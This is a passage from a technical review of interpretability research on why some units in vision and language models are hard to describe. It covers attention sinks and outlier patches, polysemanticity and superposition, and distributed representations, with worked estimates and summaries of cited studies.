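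This means car units could score highly at patch 132 of the car photograph either because the patch shows a car, or because it shows road and the encoder has stored there the fact that the picture contains cars.

How common these outliers are depends on the network. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model. Darcet and colleagues had found outliers only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, but the new study also found them in small versions of two other encoders, OpenCLIP and DeiT3. In one version of DINOv2, some patches received very high attention without having unusually long vectors. Baxevanakis and colleagues regard the cause of the outliers as an open question.

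### A few units that matter for almost any image

In some encoders, very few units are responsible for the outliers. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, tracked the longest patch vector through each layer of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on 1,000 images. Its length jumped at the MLP block of layer 6, where fewer than ten units were very active at the outlier patches whatever the image showed. Jiang and colleagues call these units, and similar ones in earlier layers, register neurons.

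They then copied each register neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and by choosing several patches they could arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random units had little effect, even when those units were given the same high activations. The effect must therefore depend on the register neurons' output vectors, which have unusually large weights in a few dimensions.

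Two further interventions matter most for attribution. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs fell by about 20 per cent. When they instead moved the activations to one extra, initially blank token, accuracy stayed at its original 71.3 per cent. The network's accuracy therefore depends on the outliers being present, but not on where they are.

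Removing a handful of these units does serious damage, so they would easily pass an ablation test. Yet they don't detect any particular object, and comparing their most activating images would not reveal what they do. Jiang and colleagues conclude that "not all neurons have a feature-related role". A large effect in an ablation therefore doesn't show that a unit carries information about what is in the image.

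The outliers may work partly as a constant. Jiang and colleagues summarise earlier research in which very large values in a few dimensions, called massive activations, acted as fixed biases for the attention layers. Their own results for DINOv2 fit this, because spreading the register neurons' activations over five extra tokens instead of one hardly changed what the last attention layer added to the other tokens.

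### Attention sinks in the language model

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 are image encoders, but the unreadable units are in a language model. Language models have a similar phenomenon, the attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention although it has little to do with the text being written. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) traces sinks to the rule that attention weights must add up to 1. A position has to distribute all its attention, even when no other token is relevant to it. In language models, much of it goes to the first token.

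In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that some visual tokens also become sinks. In LLaVA-1.5 and similar systems, certain patches, mostly in the background, received high attention whatever word the model was processing. Their vectors had extreme values in the same few dimensions as the start-of-text token's vector. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, these are dimensions 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if its value in one of these dimensions is at least 20 times the root mean square of all its values. At that threshold, one dimension accounts for nearly 10 per cent of the vector's squared length, compared with 0.02 per cent if all dimensions contributed equally.

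A visual token can have a high attention weight and hardly affect the answer. When Kang and colleagues stopped the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, which receive high attention weights, the model performed almost as well as before. Performance got clearly worse when they instead blocked attention to the same number of random visual tokens.

Attention to sinks may still be useful. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues moved part of the attention from all sinks, including those in the text, to the other visual tokens. This improved the results slightly when they did it in selected attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block), but doing it in all heads left the model unable to answer, with a score of zero on every benchmark in the comparison. The model may have worked without the visual sinks in the first experiment because the start of the text could still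 absorb the spare attention.

Studies disagree about whether outliers from the encoder become attention sinks in the language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that the language model gave the three to five visual tokens per image with the longest encoder vectors about seven times as much attention as the others. Jiang and colleagues also found encoder outliers in the attention of a version of LLaVA, and cleaned it up by moving the outliers to an extra token. But *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely ignores the encoder's outliers and forms its own sinks after the second layer. It agrees with *To Sink or Not to Sink* that the encoder's outliers and the language model's own sinks are different tokens.

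Layer depth also matters. *SAGE* (2026) shows that attention in the early and final layers falls on almost the same image regions for every prompt, while attention in the middle layers depends more on the prompt.

### Could unusual patches explain the unreadable units?

It is possible to see how a sink might raise the scores of units that have nothing to do with the image. An attention head adds up information from all positions, weighted by attention. If position p has weight α_p and vector x_p, and the matrix V determines what the head passes on, the result is:

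$$\sum_p \alpha_p\, V x_p$$

If the weights stay fixed, the gradient with respect to x_p is proportional to α_p. A patch with seven times the usual attention would then have seven times the usual gradient, which would raise the score of every unit active there, including units that are active at every sink regardless of the image.

Unusual patches can also lower the scores, because GPT-J rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each block. If a patch's vector is ten times as long as usual, whatever a unit adds to it changes its direction only about a tenth as much. If that patch also received seven times the usual attention, the scores would be about 0.7 times their usual size. The two figures come from different networks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that we can't assume unusual patches inflate the scores.

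The supplement's table contains weak evidence for this. L9.u15864 is in the top 20 at patch 182 in two different photographs, and the only other entry for that patch belongs to L10.u4819, another recurring unreadable unit. If the patches are numbered row by row, patch 182 is at the edge of the image, where plain background is common. But in other photographs, both units score at the same patches as readable units about tennis or animals.

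The link between unusual patches and the captioning system's unreadable units is therefore a conjecture that none of these studies tested. They also don't report whether BEIT, the system's encoder, has outliers. BEIT's vectors have 1,024 numbers, like those of "Large" vision transformers, the smallest size at which Darcet and colleagues found outliers in DINOv2. But they found none in DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, so BEIT's size alone isn't reliable evidence that it has outliers.

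The first step in testing the conjecture would require no new training. One could measure the lengths of BEIT's 196 output vectors for the seven photographs and check whether those for patches such as 132 and 182 are outliers. One could then move any outliers to an extra token, as Jiang and colleagues did, and see whether L9.u15864 still ranks among the top units.

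## Does one unit stand for several unrelated things?

A unit may be hard to describe because it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts or promotes several unrelated words. The idea comes from research on image classifiers and predates the decoding of units into tokens.

### Cats, cars and dogs

According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Nguyen and colleagues were the first in machine learning to mention such units, in a 2016 paper that described "multifaceted" neurons that respond to many different types of feature. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article, made the idea popular with a unit that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies, and suggested that single units may be the wrong things to interpret.

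*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known account, based on InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. One of its units, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share a visual property, such as a pair of round, shiny objects, one can start with a meaningless image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to make the unit more active. In *Zoom In*, the resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a feature common to all three.

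Units that stand for several unrelated things make it much harder to trace how a network works. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the connection between them could stand for 25 different relations.

Olah and colleagues also found a place where InceptionV1 mixes concepts it had already separated. One layer contains a unit that detects cars by looking for windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no pure car unit and spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so an inability to tell them apart can't explain the mixture. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can recover which of the two was there.

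### How sharing can work

Superposition has since acquired a more exact meaning: a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog", that the network represents as a direction. In the simplest model, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use for their survey of the subject, a hidden vector is a sum of such directions:

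$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here f_i is the strength of feature i in the input and d_i is its direction. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. If there are more than m features, some directions overlap, and a readout of one feature also picks up part of another, an effect called interference.

The smallest example stores two features in a single number. Let f₁ be 1 if a picture contains a dog and f₂ be 1 if it contains a car, and store only h = f₁ − f₂. The network then reads a positive h as a dog and a negative h as a car, using the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

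| The picture contains | h | Dog readout, ReLU(h) | Car readout, ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a car | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. Suppose dogs and cars each appear in 5 per cent of pictures, independently. Both appear in 0.25 per cent, and each such picture causes two errors, so the average is 0.005 errors per picture. A network that stored dogs perfectly and always output "no car" would average 0.05 errors, ten times as many. If each feature appeared in half of all pictures, the two methods would make equally many errors. Sharing therefore causes fewer errors when features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs.

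The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of h captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

The same trick works for three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, the readout is exact because ReLU removes the negative interference with the other two. If all three are equally strong, they add up to zero, as they would for an empty picture, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

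These examples show that sharing can work, but not that training leads to it. Elhage and colleagues tested this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training small networks to compress a list of features and reconstruct it. They varied how sparse and important the features were. According to Shi and colleagues, the trained networks represented some features in their own dimensions, stored others in shared directions and dropped the rest.

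### Other ways to end up with several meanings

If a layer has more features than units, some units must help represent more than one feature. But a unit can have several meanings without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes many researchers and grantmakers for treating superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing.

The features may instead not be aligned with the units. Suppose a layer has two units, where a dog produces the activations (1, 0) and a car produces (0, 1). Each unit has one meaning. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, a dog produces (0.71, 0.71) and a car produces (−0.71, 0.71), so the second unit responds equally to dogs and cars. The two directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers the original activations. The features are therefore not in superposition, although looking at one unit at a time would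 suggest that they are.

Rotation is more plausible in the residual stream than in the units of an MLP block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain that an MLP block applies its activation function to each unit separately, which makes the individual units special. The residual stream has no comparable step. In the example, GELU would turn the first unit's −0.71 into about −0.17 but its 0.71 into 0.54, so turning the vectors back would no longer undo the rotation. An MLP block can still mix features, but the choice of axes affects what the network computes.

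Units can also acquire several meanings by accident. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can happen even when there are enough units for every feature. Training starts from random weights, so some unit will match a given feature slightly better than the others. If training also favours sparse activations, this unit's advantage grows until it is the only one that represents the feature. If the same unit starts out as the best match for two unrelated features, it may end up representing both.

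With n features and m units, two given features have the same leading unit with probability 1/m. There are about n²/2 pairs, so about n²/(2m) of them collide. In about half of these collisions, both features push the unit in the same direction, so they interfere and one has to move to another unit. In the rest, one feature makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative, so both can stay. The expected number of polysemantic units is therefore about n²/(4m). For 256 features, this is 64 in a layer of 256 units and still 4 in a layer of 4,096 units, which has 16 units for every feature. Simulations across this range of sizes matched the estimate well. The layer would need 16,384 units to reduce the expected number to one.

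Unlike GPT-J, this toy network is trained on examples that contain only one feature at a time, so sharing a unit never causes an error. Its hidden layer also has no activation function, so a unit can represent one feature with positive values and another with negative ones. In GPT-J, GELU would nearly erase the negative values. The gated units of newer models can have large activations of either sign, so this kind of sharing might work better in them.

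Shi and colleagues name rotation, redundancy created by noise during training, and superposition as competing explanations for polysemantic units. They conclude that nobody has measured how much each contributes in trained models. Barez and colleagues say that superposition "remains a hypothesis" for large language models. Finding polysemantic units does not confirm superposition, since the other causes would produce them too.

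It is unclear how many units are polysemantic, because the usual ways of finding out are unreliable. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that the inputs that most strongly activate random directions in a language model show coherent patterns about as often as those that most strongly activate trained units. A few striking patterns are therefore weak evidence about what a unit represents. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that, in language models, the inputs that make a unit look polysemantic may just share a word with several senses. For example, a unit that responds to "bank" in texts about both money and rivers might detect the word rather than two concepts.

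### The words behind CLIP's units

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured what single units of an image encoder contribute to the output. They translated the results into words by comparing directions in CLIP's shared space with the vectors of texts.

They first needed a way to measure a unit's contribution. CLIP's image encoder adds a class token to the image patches, and this token's final vector becomes the representation of the whole image. A unit's direct effect is what it adds to the class token, multiplied by the final projection into the shared space. In CLIP, the direct effects of the MLP blocks are nearly the same for every image, so they reveal little. The indirect effect is the change in output that ordinary ablation measures, here replacing the unit's activations with their average instead of zero. It includes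 every route through the network, but self-repair can hide much of what the unit does.

Gandelsman and colleagues chose a route between these two. A unit adds its output vector to the image patches, later attention heads copy some of it to the class token, and the projection carries it into the shared space. The sum over all later heads is the unit's second-order effect. With w for the unit's output vector and A_i for its activation at token i, the effect for one image is:

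$$\phi = \sum_{\ell'}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\left(A_i\,\alpha_i^{\ell',h}\right)\left(P\,V^{\ell',h}\,w\right)$$

The first sum runs over the layers after the unit's own, the second over the attention heads in each layer, and the third over all tokens. α is the attention that the class token pays to token i in a given head, V is the matrix that determines what this head passes on, and P is the projection into the shared space. (The formula leaves out the rescaling steps.)

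The first bracket depends on the image and is large if the unit is active at patches the head attends to. The second contains only trained weights, so each head turns the unit's output into one fixed direction in the shared space. The image determines how much each head's direction contributes to the total.

Most of the experiments measured how accurately ViT-B-32, a 12-layer version of CLIP, classified ImageNet photographs. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the effects of all units in a layer at once, replacing each effect with its average over about 5,000 training images. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, which are just before or among the attention layers that contribute most to the output.

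They compared the two kinds of effect for layer 9:

| Effect | Accuracy after ablating the layer | Variance along the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Surprisingly, removing one route lowers accuracy more than removing all of them, probably because of self-repair. The second-order ablation changes the contributions to the final output after the later layers have run, so those layers can't compensate.

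The last column shows how much of the variation in a unit's effect lies along a single direction. The figure is 48.2 per cent, so slightly more than half lies in other directions. But Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each unit's second-order effect with its average plus a varying amount of this one direction, and accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that one direction per unit is enough, at least for classifying photographs.

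Each unit also matters for less than 2 per cent of images, and it pushes the output in roughly the same direction on all of them. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a unit's effect with its average on the other images, the network lost little accuracy. Doing the same on the 100 images with the largest effects caused a significant drop.

To turn this direction into words, they approximated it by a weighted sum of text vectors:

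$$r \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\, t_j$$

Here r is the unit's direction and t_j is CLIP's vector for a text. Only a few of the weights γ_j may be nonzero. The algorithm picks texts one at a time, looking for the one that best matches what the previous texts leave unexplained. The texts came from a list of the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words, or from about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for ImageNet's categories. With 128 texts per unit, accuracy came close to that of the original network. Full descriptions did better than single words only when the sums were short.

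The four texts printed for each unit are mostly easy to read:

| Unit in layer 9 | Top words | Among the top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | falling snowflakes; a person in extreme weather |
| 391 | woodworking, swelling (negative), cedar, heirloom | a wooden sled; a wooden cutting board |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | a lime garnish; a melting popsicle |
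| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | a stretch limousine; a pinstriped suit; a Bullmastiff's neck folds |

A negative weight means that the unit pushes the image's vector away from the word. Gandelsman and colleagues consider unit 2914 polysemantic because it promotes both yachts and cabriolets, and the images it affects most include both boats and cars. But one could also see wealth as a common theme. It fits the yacht, the cabriolet, the limousine and the pinstriped suit, and Cirrus is a maker of private aircraft as well as a type of cloud. Only the dog's neck is hard to fit in. Whether a unit has one meaning or several depends partly on how broad a concept one accepts.

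A long enough list of words can rebuild a direction without describing it, so the accuracy with 128 texts doesn't settle the matter either. The shared space in this version of CLIP has 512 dimensions. If the 30,000 word vectors pointed in random directions, the best 128 of them could reproduce about 99 per cent of the squared length of any vector, and the best four about 13 per cent. Real word vectors are less evenly spread, so they would do worse. The photographs are better evidence, because the words were chosen without reference to them.

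### Fooling CLIP with unrelated concepts

If a unit promotes two concepts, adding one of them to a picture should also push the output towards the other. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this by generating pictures that CLIP would misclassify. To make it mistake a ship for a truck, for example, they picked the 100 units from layers 8 to 10 that did most to separate the two categories. They took 25 words with a large influence on the decision from these units' word lists and removed synonyms of "truck". A language model wrote descriptions combining a ship with some of these words, and an image generator turned the descriptions into 100 pictures. They repeated this three times and removed pictures that showed the wrong objects.

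The table gives the average number of successful pictures out of 100. The "random units" method used the same procedure with 100 units picked at random. The "similar words" method selected words without using the units, by taking those whose vectors were closest to the difference between the two categories.

| Object shown → CLIP's answer | Random units | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
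|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The second-order method did best in every comparison, but most of its pictures failed. For birds and frogs, its lead over similar words was smaller than the variation between runs. The results support the idea that the word lists contain real links between concepts, but they don't establish what any single unit means, because every attack used 100 units together.

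In a second application, Gandelsman and colleagues located an object in a picture by averaging the activation maps of the 200 units whose directions best matched the object's name. This labelled 78.1 per cent of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 76.5 per cent for the best earlier method they tested. The units therefore seem to be active at the object's location, as well as on pictures that contain it.

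The method has two limits for studying unreadable units. First, it can describe a unit only with texts from its list. A unit whose direction matched no concept would still get a set of common English words, and almost any such set would pass GPT-J's readability test. Second, the formula treats attention as fixed. It includes what a unit sends through the attention heads, but not any change the unit causes in their attention patterns, which Gandelsman and colleagues leave for future work. The register neurons in OpenCLIP create outlier patches that attract attention, so most of their effect could come from such changes, which the formula leaves out.

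### Looking beyond the strongest examples

The descriptions of the InceptionV1 unit and the yacht unit are based largely on inputs that activate them strongly. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest activations account for only a small percentage of a unit's causal effect. Inputs that activate the unit more weakly often show something quite different, which one can't infer from the strongest examples. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit's activation as a weighted sum of concepts, such as roughly three times the strength of "dog" plus once the strength of "grass". One can test such a description by using it to predict the unit's activations on new images.

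This can be consistent with the finding that a CLIP unit matters for less than 2 per cent of images, though the two seem to conflict. Two per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is 1,000 images, and researchers typically look at only the top ten or twenty. A unit could have nearly all its effect within those 1,000 images but little of it in the top ten. The two studies also measure effects differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

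So a unit with a clear label may have other meanings that don't appear in the examples that activate it most strongly. GPT-J's water unit, for example, might also respond weakly to something unrelated to water.

PURE, a method that Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues published in 2024, separates a unit's meanings by tracing what activated it. For each of the images that activate the unit most, PURE estimates how much every unit in the layer below contributed, then groups images with similar patterns of contributions. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the cat images should activate it through units for fur and ears, and the car images through units for wheels and windows. PURE treats each group as a separate "virtual" unit. Dreyer and colleagues applied it to ResNet image classifiers. As measured with CLIP, images within a group resembled each other more than they did in groups formed by comparing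 activations alone.

Splitting a unit with PURE would not change how it decodes. An MLP unit has the same output vector whether a cat or a car activates it, so all its virtual units share one list of tokens. PURE could explain why a unit is active on unrelated images, but it couldn't divide a confusing token list into two clear ones.

A unit in the captioning system might respond to many kinds of images and still promote a single group of words. It would then be polysemantic, but its word list would be readable. Polysemanticity can explain the unreadable lists only if the unit's output vector combines several concepts.

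### Would a mixture of concepts decode to nonsense?

None of these studies calculates how many concepts a unit could combine before its token list became unreadable, but a rough estimate is possible. The list's readability depends on whether the tokens for the unit's concepts still score higher than the highest-scoring unrelated token.

GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Suppose that the rows of the unembedding matrix are all equally long, so that decoding simply ranks tokens by cosine similarity, and that the unrelated tokens point in random directions. The cosine between two random vectors then averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A standard formula puts the highest of N random draws at about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. For 50,000 tokens:

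$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 50{,}000}{4096}} \approx 0.073$$

This is slightly too high, and the average maximum would be nearer 0.066. The larger figure makes the test a little stricter.

Now suppose that a concept's own tokens, such as "horse" and "horses", have a cosine of 0.3 with its direction. If a unit's output vector is an equal mixture of k concepts at right angles to each other, it equals their sum divided by √k. A token that belongs to one concept and is unrelated to the others then has this cosine with the mixture:

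$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{k}}$$

| Concepts in the unit | Cosine of each concept's tokens | Compared with the best chance match (0.073) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 4.1 times as high |
| 2 | 0.212 | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 0.173 | 2.4 times |
| 5 | 0.134 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 0.095 | 1.3 times |
| 17 | 0.073 | equal |

So a unit that stands for two or three concepts should produce a mixed but readable list, such as "horse", "kitchen", "horses", "stove" and "pony". It would have to stand for about 17 concepts before their words became hard to pick out from chance matches.

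The result depends heavily on the assumed starting cosine of 0.3. At 0.15, four concepts would be enough to reach chance level. With three concepts, the tokens stay above chance as long as the starting cosine is higher than 0.126. The published lists don't show which value is realistic, but anyone with the model could calculate the cosines for its readable units in a few minutes.

The other assumptions are also simplifications. Real token vectors form clusters and differ in length, and decoding gives long ones higher scores, so some unrelated tokens may score well above 0.073. Concepts may overlap, which usually makes them easier to read because each raises the scores of the others' tokens. The estimate also assumes that a unit's vector can be read with the unembedding matrix and that each of the unit's concepts has matching tokens.

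Concepts can also have unequal shares. If one contributes 0.9 to the vector and another 0.44, their tokens have cosines of 0.27 and 0.13. If the first concept has enough tokens, they would fill the top ten, and the unit would seem to have only one meaning. Some of GPT-J's readable units could be polysemantic in this way.

### What the printed lists suggest

The estimate predicts that some tokens in each of the supplement's five-token lists will share a concept. If all five tokens come from the unit's concepts and the unit has no more than four, at least two tokens must belong to the same concept. If the unit has only two concepts, at least three tokens must share one.

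The top tokens for L12.u4638 are "wash", "Darkness", "Caps", "blush" and "Highest", and no two are obviously related. If the unit stands for several unrelated concepts, it would need at least five to explain these tokens, and probably more. With five concepts and five equally strong tokens for each, the top five tokens would all come from different concepts only about 6 per cent of the time. With 17 such concepts, this would happen about 59 per cent of the time.

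L9.u15864, the unit that recurs most often, is a better candidate for a small mixture of concepts. Two of its tokens mark documentation in computer code, so it might combine code with advertisements and something else. But code and advertisements would not help to caption photographs of tennis, houses and rivers. If the unit also represented a concept that did help, such as "outdoor scene", words for that concept should appear in the list too, unless the concept was only a small part of the mixture.

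Lists of word fragments are even harder to explain as a mixture of concepts. A unit that combined a bicycle with a pizza might promote "bi", "cy" and "p" if the model's tokenizer split the words that way, but these would be pieces of recognisable words, as in MiniGPT-4. There is no reason to expect a mixture of ordinary concepts to produce "onds", "rog" and "lys".

The readability test can't reveal polysemanticity. A unit that promoted five words about cats and five about cars would pass with ten out of ten. So a mixture of two or three concepts doesn't explain most of the 50 per cent of high-scoring units that fail the test.

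The recurrence of L9.u15864 in five of the seven photographs is further evidence against a small mixture. In CLIP, a unit has a significant effect on less than 2 per cent of images, even though it may serve several concepts. If GPT-J's units were equally selective and the photographs unrelated, the expected number of units that matter in five of seven photographs would be only about 0.03, out of 458,752. This figure is only a rough guide, because GPT-J is a different network and reaching the top 20 is a different criterion from having a significant effect in CLIP. But it suggests that this unit is active far more generally than a typical detector of two or three things.

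A mixture could still produce noise if a unit contributed a little to dozens of concepts at once. Its list of tokens would then be almost useless for identifying any of them, and each concept would depend mainly on the many other units that also contributed a little to it.

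## Is the meaning spread over many units?

A concept can depend on dozens of units even if each of those units serves only that concept. This is separate from polysemanticity, which concerns how many concepts a unit serves. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the traditional terms "local coding" for encoding a concept in a single unit and "distributed representation" for encoding it in a pattern across several units.

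Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the second term covers two different arrangements. His examples are coloured shapes, which he takes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. Suppose a layer has to represent four shapes in four colours, using units that are either on or off:

| Units in the layer | What each unit stands for | What a green square activates |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | one coloured shape | the green-square unit |
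| 8 | one colour or one shape | the green unit and the square unit |
| 4 | nothing by itself | one of the 16 possible on-off patterns |

The eight-unit and four-unit layers both spread the green square over several units. Olah calls the eight-unit arrangement composition and the four-unit arrangement superposition, and argues that they compete. A layer can store only about as many features as it has units if the features can occur in any combination, but the number it can store grows exponentially with the number of units if they never occur together.

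Composition can't explain GPT-J's unreadable units, because a unit for green should decode to "green". Spreading a concept over many units makes a unit unreadable only if that unit's output vector points mostly away from the concept's words.

### Two noisy lists that add up to a word

Meaning can be spread over several units when the unwanted parts of their output vectors cancel. For example, two units that write to a two-dimensional residual stream might be active only on pictures of horses, always together and equally strongly. If unit P has the output vector (1, 3) and unit Q has (1, −3), together they add (2, 0).

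| Token | Row in the unembedding matrix | Score from P | Score from Q | Score from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| pony | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| lys | (0.5, 1) | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| www | (0.5, −1) | −2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| rog | (0, 1) | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| ; | (0, −1) | −3 | 3 | 0 |

P decodes to "lys" and "rog", and Q to "www" and ";". Their sum decodes to "horse" and "pony". Neither unit is polysemantic, since both respond only to horses and the fragments they promote never reach the output. The cancellation doesn't have to be perfect. If P is twice as active as Q, "horse" is still highest at 6, ahead of "lys" and "pony" at 4.5 each.

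Training changes the weights according to the network's final output, so it doesn't directly push any single unit's vector towards a readable direction. Each layer of GPT-J has 16,384 units but only 4,096 dimensions to write to, so many different combinations of units can add up to the same vector.

Decoding is linear, so adding the columns for P and Q gives the scores for the two units together. This requires the scores of every token, not just the top ten, because in a real vocabulary "horse" might rank 300th for each unit and appear in neither printed list.

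With many units, the unwanted parts don't need to be opposites. Suppose that each unit's output vector has a cosine of *a* with the concept's direction and is otherwise random. If *K* such units are equally active, the shared part of their sum grows with *K*, while the random parts partly cancel and grow only with √*K*. The cosine between the sum and the concept's direction is then about:

$$\frac{a\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{1-a^2+a^2K}}$$

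The table uses *a* = 0.1. As in the earlier estimate for mixtures, "horse" has a cosine of 0.3 with the concept's direction, and the best chance match scores 0.073.

| Units added together | Cosine with the concept's direction | Cosine with "horse" | Compared with the best chance match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.4 times |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.091 | 1.2 times |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.145 | 2.0 times |
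| 100 | 0.71 | 0.213 | 2.9 times |

The list from one unit would look like noise, the list from ten units combined would be barely better than chance, and the list from a hundred would be readable. This would fit the ablation results for GPT-J, where the noun's probability seems to depend on a great many small contributions. But the calculation shows only that spreading could make units unreadable, and the value of 0.1 is a guess.

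### From random directions to Net2Vec

Single units may be the wrong thing to look at. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared single units in image classifiers with random combinations of units. The single units seemed no easier to interpret, which suggested that the meaning might lie in the layer as a whole.

*Network Dissection* (2017) tested this idea on the 256 units of one layer in AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to classify scenes. If units are no better than random directions, rotating the layer's axes should change which concepts the axes match but not how interpretable they are overall. Instead, interpretability fell as the rotations became larger. The units of this network are therefore more interpretable than random directions, though other directions may be better still.

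Fong and Vedaldi looked for better directions in *Net2Vec* (2018). For each of many labelled visual concepts, they learned a weight for every filter (the convolutional counterpart of a unit) so that the weighted sum detected the concept as well as possible. Most concepts needed several filters, and many filters helped to encode several concepts. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) also describes learned representations as distributed in both of these ways.

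In language models, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) similarly found that combinations of a few polysemantic units could pick out some concepts cleanly.

Comparing a weighted sum of units with the best single unit favours the sum, because the sum can always match that unit on the data used to fit it by giving all other units a weight of zero. Better detection by the sum therefore shows that the information is present across several units, but not that the rest of the network uses it in that form.

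### Comparing units and directions with human participants

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) asked in *Local vs Distributed Representations* whether people find learned directions easier to understand than single units. They selected 80 units from 43 layers of ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

For each unit, they took the 300 validation images that activated it most and collected the activations of the whole layer in a matrix *A*, with one row per image. They then approximated this matrix by a product of two smaller ones:

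$$A \approx Z D^{\top}$$

*D* contains ten directions, each a pattern of activity across the layer's units, and *Z* gives the strength of each direction in each image. Neither matrix may contain negative numbers, which tends to leave many entries at or near zero. Colin and colleagues kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

Participants saw two sets of nine images side by side. One set strongly activated a unit or direction, and the other activated it least. Participants had to decide which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating set. Each person completed 40 trials, all with single units or all with directions.

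Colin and colleagues recruited 560 people for three experiments. After removing those who failed the practice or attention checks, they analysed 15,720 responses from 393 participants.

In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues tried to match the categories of the strongly and weakly activating images so that participants could not choose an image by category alone. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, for example, participants can choose the image without a monkey and never work out what the unit responds to. The third experiment combined photographs with synthetic images.

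| Experiment | Correct with single units | Correct with directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| Photographs and synthetic images | 74.1% | 80.0% | 5.9 points |

All three differences are statistically significant, although the first only barely is (p = 0.04). Guessing would give 50 per cent correct answers, so the raw scores understate the gaps. If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, then in the second experiment they recognised it in 52 per cent of trials with single units and 70 per cent with directions.

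The advantage of directions over single units grew with depth in all three experiments. In the last of ResNet50's four blocks, accuracy with single units was much lower in the second experiment than in the first. This suggests that the category shortcut had made some deep units look clearer than they were, but the overall advantage of directions didn't differ significantly between the two experiments.

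Colin and colleagues also measured importance by setting the activation of a unit, or the activation along a direction, to zero and recording how far the logit fell, averaged over the 300 most activating images. Directions mattered significantly more than units everywhere except in the first block, and this difference, like the one in readability, grew with depth. However, the experiments don't establish whether directions have a larger readability advantage when the feature is more important to the decision. Part of the difference in importance may be due to the method, because removing a direction can change the activations of many units at once.

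These results support looking beyond single units, but they fit polysemanticity just as well as meaning spread over many units. Suppose a unit responds to both cats and cars. A direction fitted to the 300 images that activate it most could isolate the cats, and participants would find the cats easier to recognise than the mixture. That would happen even if another unit in the layer responded only to cats. Colin and colleagues also warn that the task measures how visually coherent a set of images is, which is only a rough proxy for whether people understand the feature.

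### Dictionaries for whole layers

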